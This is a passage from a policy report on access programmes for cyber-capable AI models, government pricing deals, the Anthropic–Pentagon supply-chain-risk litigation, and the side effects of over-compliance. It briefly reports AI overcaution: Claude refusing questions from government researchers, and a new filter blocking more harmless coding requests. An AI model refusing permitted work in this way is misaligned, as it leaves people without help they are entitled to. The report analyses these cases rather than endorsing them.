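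These tiers differ mainly in their safeguards rather than their price. Anthropic described an earlier version of the programme as free to join, and members pay for the models they use.

### Daybreak

OpenAI opened its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI must still approve each applicant, but by September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, far more than Glasswing admitted.

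OpenAI's Daybreak has two access tiers, Blue and Red. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* says that Blue launched with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model, with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Red offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which will help write attack code that general models often refuse to produce. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that 16 large security vendors joined as partners when OpenAI introduced the tiers in August. Their customers can benefit from the models without applying to OpenAI themselves.

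On 3 September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, electric grids, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such organisations have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences.

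The $1 billion figure overstates what OpenAI is giving up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* points out that the money is credit against OpenAI's own products. Serving a customer presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price, and the credits may also win it long-term customers. OpenAI wants defenders to use the credits within six months, and it did not say in the announcement what they would pay afterwards. If the later price is more than access is worth to a water company, the company will leave when the subsidy ends.

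### What defenders found and fixed

In an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 22 May, Anthropic published early results, reporting that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Outsiders cannot check this total, because publishing the details before repairs are ready would help attackers.

Some partners reported more specific figures. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla's growing experience with such tools may explain part of that increase.

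The most thoroughly checked figures are for open-source software. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (90.6 per cent) as real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as serious. The model therefore seldom reported a flaw that did not exist, but it fairly often rated flaws as more serious than they were.

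Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched only 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked the company to slow down. More credits would not have helped them much, since they needed people to check reports and write patches. Of the $104 million that Anthropic initially committed, only the $4 million in donations could pay wages.

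Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, led to more repairs. Business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. These flaws may have been less serious, and a company can change its own software without waiting for volunteers. Still, the figures suggest that many defenders could get a good deal of protection from a generally available model without joining a restricted programme.

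OpenAI has published less. It said that American water utilities had used credits from an earlier offer to find and repair flaws without interrupting supply, but gave no numbers. OpenAI also founded a repair effort called Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, joined it, but that figure doesn't show how many flaws were repaired.

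None of these figures measures how many attacks the programmes prevented. If more utilities apply for credits than OpenAI can support, it could find out by choosing among equally suitable applicants by lottery and asking an outside evaluator to compare break-ins and repair times at the winners and the losers after a year.

### Near-free offers to the US government

The largest discounts have gone to the US government, mostly for office work. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced two agreements within a week. Under the first, OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Under the second, Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. A GSA spokesperson said ChatGPT had previously been priced at $191 a year per user, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid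 $191,000 a year (Washington Examiner, *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*).

FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees used the offers, which also included Google's Gemini. The renewal terms were less generous. FedScoop found that Google's customers would have to renew at a price per user and that OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically. Anthropic had published only an end date, 30 September 2026.

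OpenAI replaced its $1 deal with one that charges agencies for what they use. Under the terms in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), agencies pay half the usual price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user a month. The agreement runs from October 2026 to December 2028 and also covers state, local and tribal governments. GSA lists a 40 per cent discount on Claude until January 2029 and a price of $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

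An agency with 1,000 staff who each use $20 worth of ChatGPT a month at the normal price would pay $120,000 a year under the new deal. That is half the normal price, but the introductory price was $1. FedScoop reports GSA's claim that its programme of such deals, which also covers other software, has saved nearly $1.7 billion. The real saving depends on what agencies would have bought at full price.

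The cheap first year probably made agencies more dependent on AI, because staff formed habits and some offices will have built procedures around one product that would be tedious to rebuild around another. It is less clear that they became dependent on a single company, because three rivals made almost free offers at the same time. OpenAI's new deal also has no minimum commitment, so an agency can move some work elsewhere without paying for unused licences. Neither GSA nor the companies appear to have published figures on how quickly agencies could switch.

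The 2025 deals show that providers will charge one group of customers far less than others, but the deals were not designed to favour defenders over attackers. OpenAI's 2026 agreement comes closer to doing that, and is the clearest documented case of differential pricing for security. It approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price, while those that want the more dangerous Red tier must request it and pay the full commercial rate.

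Credits for defenders are also well documented at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But no provider appears to charge unverified customers higher prices to deter attackers. The 600 in the earlier example remains hypothetical, because providers will not sell unverified customers the less restricted models at any price. Tax incentives for utilities that adopt AI defences are also only a proposal.

### Competition and fairness

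Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power in the security industry. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, had access to Mythos Preview from the first day of Glasswing. A start-up with a competing product did not, and could have lost customers before it was able to apply.

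Competition law offers the start-up limited help. The main US statute on price discrimination covers goods, not services, and the *Colgate* ruling leaves most American companies free to choose their customers. EU law forbids a dominant company from treating similar business customers differently in a way that puts some at a disadvantage. But the start-up would have to show that Anthropic was dominant, which is doubtful while OpenAI sells comparable models. Anthropic could also argue that vetted and unvetted firms are different kinds of customer.

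Rivals of the big developers might complain about the $1 deals instead. Such prices are almost certainly below cost, but under a 1993 Supreme Court ruling a rival must also show that the seller could later recover its losses through higher prices. With three companies making similar offers, none could easily recover its losses that way. OpenAI and Anthropic would run a greater legal risk if they agreed on what to charge security firms or which ones to exclude.

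Apart from legal objections, access tiers draw complaints about fairness. When Glasswing began, the independent developer Simon Willison welcomed the effort but called Anthropic's decision not to release the model "bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners". Anthropic can answer that it has since opened a tier to individuals, and that repairing a flaw in Firefox protects everyone who uses the browser. This is a good answer for users of widely shared software, but a weaker one for a town whose pump controllers run on unusual code that no large partner will ever examine. Credits for small utilities are therefore easier to defend than credits for Apple. Even where credits are offered, a small utility may not get help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns applicants that the company guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

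Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It sells its own security scanner, yet other security firms need its approval for each product in which they want to use its less restricted models. They have to tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how. An outside body could handle these applications and tell Anthropic only its verdict, so firms would not have to reveal their plans to a competitor. Anthropic already accepts certificates from CREST, an organisation that accredits security testers, as evidence for Red Team Access, but makes the final decision itself.

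## What happens when a provider refuses its own government?

In February 2026, six months after Anthropic's $1 offer to the US government, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude because the company would not let the Pentagon use the model for two purposes. Two court rulings in the dispute appear to contradict each other, and both were still in force in early December 2026.

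### The contract and the two refused uses

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partner companies. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

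Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

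In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

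Anthropic's limits rule out some lawful uses. For example, American law has often allowed agencies to buy the location records of millions of phones from data brokers without a warrant. No agency has enough staff to read them all, but a model could combine them with other records and work out where each person sleeps and which doctor they visit. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for this kind of analysis. Its objection to autonomous weapons was more practical, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for them yet.

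### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

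Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already used it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post of his own, adding that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

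Some reports date the designation to that day, but Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The letter was also narrower than the post. Under the post, a company that made army boots could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. The letter excluded Anthropic only from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through contractors.

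Negotiations continued after the formal determination. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Is a refusal to sell a veto?

The Pentagon's best argument is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a supplier should not add its own limits. A commander who has planned an operation around a tool needs to know it will work. Michael told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, but even calling for an exception would be unworkable with a missile minutes away.

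Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor supplying a mission-critical system while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that it had sold a product with stated limits, and the Pentagon had bought it on those terms. A company can decline to sell its product for a task if it thinks the product will fail or the task is wrong. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so Anthropic was hardly holding a veto.

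The effect of a refusal depends on how quickly the government can switch providers. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* quotes Michael as saying in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and that adding a model to classified systems takes far more work than putting software on a public cloud. Until the Pentagon had a replacement, Anthropic's refusal could have worked much like a veto. That is a good reason to hire a second supplier and insist on an orderly handover, but it does not explain why companies supplying unrelated goods, such as army boots, should have to stop using Claude.

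### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon based its designation on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court. One law, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin heard the challenge involving that law in San Francisco, together with the challenge to the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online.

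The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under this act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| 2026 | San Francisco (section 3252 and the online orders) | Washington (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the designation and Trump's ban | |
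| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The same three judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

In April, the court refused Anthropic's request for a stay, so the FASCSA designation remained in force, but the decision did not settle whether the designation was lawful. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche nonetheless welcomed the decision as a "stay" that allowed the government to designate Anthropic, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports.

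The August coverage could mislead in the other direction. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* mentions only at the end that Anthropic was still fighting a second designation. On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael posted that "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was true under FASCSA, which Lin's ruling did not cover, though it may have looked like defiance of the court.

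### Why Anthropic won in San Francisco

The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after the online announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later backed away from this claim. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before using it.

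The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like ordinary hardware, according to *Judge*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). This argument applies equally to the models that would replace Claude.

This left only the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust Anthropic. In his memo, Michael attributed the loss of trust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and by April officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos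 model.

Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it. She found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the law did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost a separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures.

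The judge set aside the section 3252 designation and issued a permanent injunction. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and said the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA is broader than section 3252 and does not require a hostile supplier or malicious intent. It did not say that Lin had misread section 3252. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it was enough for the majority that Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain the Pentagon's operations, even if the company could not alter the model afterwards.

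According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude would not answer questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

Lin's account makes both incidents look less serious. In what appears to be one of these incidents, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The complaint about an operation came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

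The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of what Anthropic said in public. The two explanations are hard to separate because Anthropic and the Pentagon were publicly arguing about the same clause they were negotiating in private. The failed talks more easily explain the narrower FASCSA designation than Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

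Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she thought Anthropic fit the act's definition, but this appears to be a mistake, because that view would have supported the majority.

The majority's reading could apply far beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff to a war zone without protection. Supporters of the ruling can answer that courts know little about military software, and that a mistaken exclusion does less harm than a failure in combat. This answer is stronger for a model that controls a weapon than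 for one that drafts a budget report.

### What was in force in December 2026

The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. A company that uses Claude to write software for the Pentagon must remove Claude from that work if a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing. The company can still use Claude in its work for a bank, and the Agriculture Department can still buy Claude. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform on 27 February but now lists Claude again. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that it is less clear whether contractors can use Claude for their own administrative work.

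The D.C. Circuit did not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Rehearing requests usually fail, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings may help Anthropic.

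Reporters had expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the September decision, says there had been no further action in the case before Lin.

### What each response cost the government

When a supplier refuses a government, the government can buy elsewhere, exclude the supplier, compel it to comply, or change its own purchasing terms. The Pentagon did or threatened each of these.

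Switching away from Anthropic took the Pentagon more than six months. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September, 195 days after the ban, that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had moved, according to the Pentagon's technology chief. The figure does not show whether the remaining tenth was trivial or the hardest part to replace. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the cost of the move.

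During the switch, the military kept using the product its leaders had called a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war. According to news reports in April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. In November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

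Excluding Anthropic led to months of litigation and a ruling that the government had violated the Constitution. The exclusion may also have made other suppliers more cautious. A source in the contracting industry said in April that companies feared losing work because of their past public positions rather than poor performance. In October, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards and deprive the government of access to advanced models such as Mythos.

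The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. It might not have worked here, because Commerce Department regulations generally let a company reject such an order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, or if it does not supply the service requested. Anthropic could have made both arguments, although Commerce can override these exceptions. The threat still worked against the Pentagon, because Lin treated it as evidence that Hegseth did not really think Anthropic was dangerous.

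Hegseth's lawful-use clause may be the most durable response. It was easy to write, and it settles which uses a supplier must permit before the military comes to depend on the product. It can also drive away a supplier that the Pentagon wants to keep. The clause does not guarantee that a model will do what the contract allows, so the Pentagon still has to test it.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its limits sound much like those Anthropic had insisted on. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no high-stakes automated decisions and "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

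The contract language that OpenAI published in February was less absolute. It let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen that limit by relaxing its own policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place regardless of the policy.

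OpenAI relied more on technical control. It kept discretion over its safeguards and ran the models in the cloud, so it could refuse a request even if the contract arguably allowed it. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". As a competitor who had just lost the work, he had a motive to criticize them, but outsiders cannot judge whether he was right without the full contract.

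The Pentagon may have cared more about who had the final say than about particular uses. In November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His complaint covered more than the dispute Lin described, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two restrictions.

Less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Under Hegseth's January order, their new contracts should also contain the lawful-use clause. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court while their companies competed to replace it.

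### Starlink in Ukraine

The Ukrainian army depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and had no replacement for it. Ukraine was not SpaceX's own government, but the case shows what can happen when a government cannot replace a supplier. SpaceX switched on the service within hours of a minister's public request in February 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion, and soldiers soon used it to communicate and to guide drones. SpaceX, foreign governments and private donors shared the cost, and Ukraine had little contractual protection.

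The best-known refusal came in September 2022, when Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with naval drones and Elon Musk refused an urgent request to turn on Starlink coverage near the coast. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that he had told engineers to switch coverage off, but Isaacson soon corrected this to say that it was already off.

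In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case, in which Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian advance in 2022, and at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. A later restriction is less in doubt, because SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had acted to limit the use of Starlink for controlling attack drones.

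The Pentagon responded by contracting for the service, confirming in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink for Ukraine. SpaceX had asked it in 2022 to take over the cost, which the company put at nearly $400 million for the following year, but Musk later withdrew the request. The New York Times reported that the contract covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Musk therefore no longer controlled coverage for those terminals, but Ukraine still depended on a foreign government. SpaceX also developed Starshield, a separate service for governments.

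### What decided the outcomes

The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because other companies offered similar models. Ukraine had no comparable alternative to SpaceX's satellite network, and the United States relied on SpaceX to launch military satellites. This difference helps explain why the Pentagon bargained with SpaceX and punished Anthropic, although Anthropic's public criticism and poor relations with the administration probably mattered too.

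It also mattered who controlled the product once it was in use. SpaceX could change Starlink's coverage at any moment, while the Pentagon's copy of Claude would keep running even if Anthropic objected. Anthropic's refusal therefore never interrupted a military operation, and the Pentagon had time to replace the model. A government that used a frontier model only through an ordinary API would be closer to Ukraine's position, because the provider could restrict its access at any moment.

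American law protected most of Anthropic's business but not its work for the Pentagon. Judge Lin blocked Trump's ban after 27 days, which let civilian agencies use Anthropic again, but the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) stayed in force. Ukraine had no comparable way to make SpaceX extend its Starlink coverage.

Anthropic's other dealings with the government both helped and hurt it. Officials wanted access to Mythos, so they had a reason to keep talking to the company, and Lin had evidence that they did not fear sabotage. But a company that sells powerful models also needs the government's cooperation on other matters, as the June export order showed.

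Anthropic could also afford to wait for the courts. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, which no court has confirmed. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. A start-up that earned most of its income from defence work might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or close before Lin's final ruling.

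## What side effects does regulating providers have?

A rule that bars some customers usually affects others too, because the provider has to guess who falls under it. Serving a barred customer can bring a large fine, while refusing a lawful one costs only the lost sale. Providers are therefore likely to over-comply, which means refusing more customers or uses than the rule requires in order to avoid breaking it.

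### The arithmetic of over-compliance

Suppose a provider earns a margin r from a customer, puts the chance that the law bars this customer at q, and would pay a penalty F for serving a barred one. Serving the customer pays only if

r > qF, so q < r ÷ F.

If a provider earns a margin of $2,000 per customer and faces a $300,000 penalty for serving a barred one, it will refuse anyone with more than a 0.67 per cent chance of being barred. For small transactions, $300,000 is the basic maximum civil fine for one violation of the Export Control Reform Act, before adjusting for inflation. If 10,000 small software firms each carry a 1 per cent risk, serving them all would earn $20 million and cost $30 million in expected penalties. The provider therefore turns them all away, although about 9,900 of them are lawful customers.

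Small customers suffer most. With the same penalty, a customer worth $200,000 would keep its account until the risk reached 67 per cent.

A check that catches 90 per cent of barred customers and never rejects a lawful one would change the result. A safe harbour is a rule that spares a provider the penalty if it did the check honestly but the customer deceived it.

| Rule | Highest initial risk the provider accepts |
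|---|---|
| $300,000 penalty, no check | 0.67% |
| $100,000 penalty, no check | 2% |
| $300,000 penalty, $1,500 check | 1.6% |
| $300,000 penalty, $500 check | 4.7% |
| $300,000 penalty, $500 check, safe harbour | 83% |

With the $500 check, the provider would serve about 9,910 of the 10,000 firms, including ten that are barred. Whether that is better than refusing everyone depends on how much harm those ten can do.

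Cutting the penalty can lead providers to skip the check, an effect the table does not show. For a customer with a 1 per cent risk, the check saves the provider about $2,700 in expected losses when the penalty is $300,000, but only about $250 when it is $30,000. At the lower penalty, the provider would therefore skip a $500 check and serve everybody. A safe harbour combined with a heavy penalty for skipping the check avoids this problem, though some providers will then do only the minimum the law accepts.

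### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The check in the table was not available that evening. If only one in fifty users with an American address was a foreign national, a $300,000 penalty would have meant an expected cost of $6,000 for each user served, far more than the revenue from most subscriptions.

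The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address and disguise their location. The order also did not stop Americans from forwarding the model's answers to foreigners. A passport check would therefore have restored service to Americans without fully achieving the order's purpose.

Within two weeks, officials and Anthropic had agreed on a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies that could use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). They could probably have drawn up the list before the cut-off and spared those organisations the interruption.

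SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes the return of Fable 5 to a nationality-verification regime. Anthropic's account mentions no such regime and instead describes a new filter against the technique that had worried officials. If that account is complete, the nationality problem remained unsolved, and another such order could have the same effect.

### What customers lost

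Fable 5 had been available to most users for only three days, and they kept Anthropic's other models, but security teams had more at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, as saying that companies were using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that a blunt restriction could split teams with foreign members and push people towards less visible workarounds.

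Legion, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, had such a team. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that its developers in Canada lost access to the models, and that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its lawsuit. A nationality check would have preserved access for Legion's American staff but not for the Canadians, whom the order covered directly. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case in July, so no court ruled on its claim.

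Some companies may not have noticed the loss at first. Mayur Upadhyaya, head of the software company APIContext, told SC Media UK that he and a manager at a large cloud company had discussed automated tasks that were set to use the newest model and stopped when it disappeared. The story is second-hand and has no numbers, but the failure is easy to believe, and customers could prevent it by naming a backup model in advance.

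Alex Stamos, the security expert who had dismissed the case for the order, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. The letter said the order had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it. More than 80 people reportedly signed over the first weekend, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories, who included executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google, know how defenders work, but many of their employers also wanted to use the models.

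Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired, or the attacks that succeeded, because of the shutdown. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, opposed the order, but figures in his *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* suggest that the damage to open-source software may have been small. He reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them. A project with such a backlog loses little if new reports stop for 18 days. A company that quickly repairs its own code, as Mozilla does, would lose more.

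One side effect continued after the shutdown ended. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not say how many more harmless requests are blocked, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

### What happened when banks had to screen customers

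Banks have screened customers for criminal links for decades, under threat of large fines. They often drop whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one, a practice known as de-risking.

British banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, according to *Debanked* (2024), a paper from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. In about half of these cases, the bank could not rule out that the customer was involved in money laundering or other financial crime. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, so not all of these closures were mistakes.

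*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful evidence on the wider damage. It examines correspondent banks, large international banks that handle foreign payments for smaller local ones. In June 2014, the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions. The previous record was $1.9 billion. Other correspondent banks reassessed their risks, and many ended relationships with local banks.

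The researchers surveyed banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey to learn which had lost a correspondent bank. They mapped the banks' branches and, using data from 2011 to 2020, compared exporters near an affected bank's branch with exporters in places that had none. The two groups' exports had followed similar trends before the cut-offs. Afterwards, the affected firms became less likely to export and earned less from exports. Domestic sales made up for only part of the loss, and the firms eventually cut jobs.

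*Broken Relationships*, the version by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues due to appear in the Review of Financial Studies, adds that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed. These exporters could be harmed without having done anything wrong, or even having been customers of the bank that paid the fine.

Collin, Cook and Soramäki measured a related effect with SWIFT data in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. When the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards put a country on its high-risk "grey list", payments into that country fell by up to 10 per cent. Payments out did not change, and the researchers found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. These results are milder than those of Borchert and colleagues, but a grey-listed country may keep many of its banking relationships, whereas the exporters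 in the other study were near a bank that had lost one.

*Illicit Finance, De-risking and Private Infrastructures* finds little evidence that the rules were the root cause of such account closures. Correspondent accounts earned banks little, so banks may have wanted to drop them anyway. Either low profits or high penalties can push r below qF, so their effects are hard to separate. The sudden fine in 2014 helps separate them because it raised the expected penalty at a known date.

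It is also unclear how much crime the rules prevented. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds, but these figures leave out criminals whom the checks deterred or forced to use more expensive methods. According to Borchert and colleagues, the high fines appear to have prevented further sanctions violations, while fines for breaking money-laundering rules kept rising. So although there is good evidence that regulating banks harmed bystanders, it is hard to tell whether the benefits justified that harm.

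AI customers can usually change suppliers more easily than a Croatian exporter can find another bank with foreign connections, so a mistaken refusal should harm them less. But switching would not help much if every provider faced the same penalty and used the same warning signs, because they would all refuse the same customers.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

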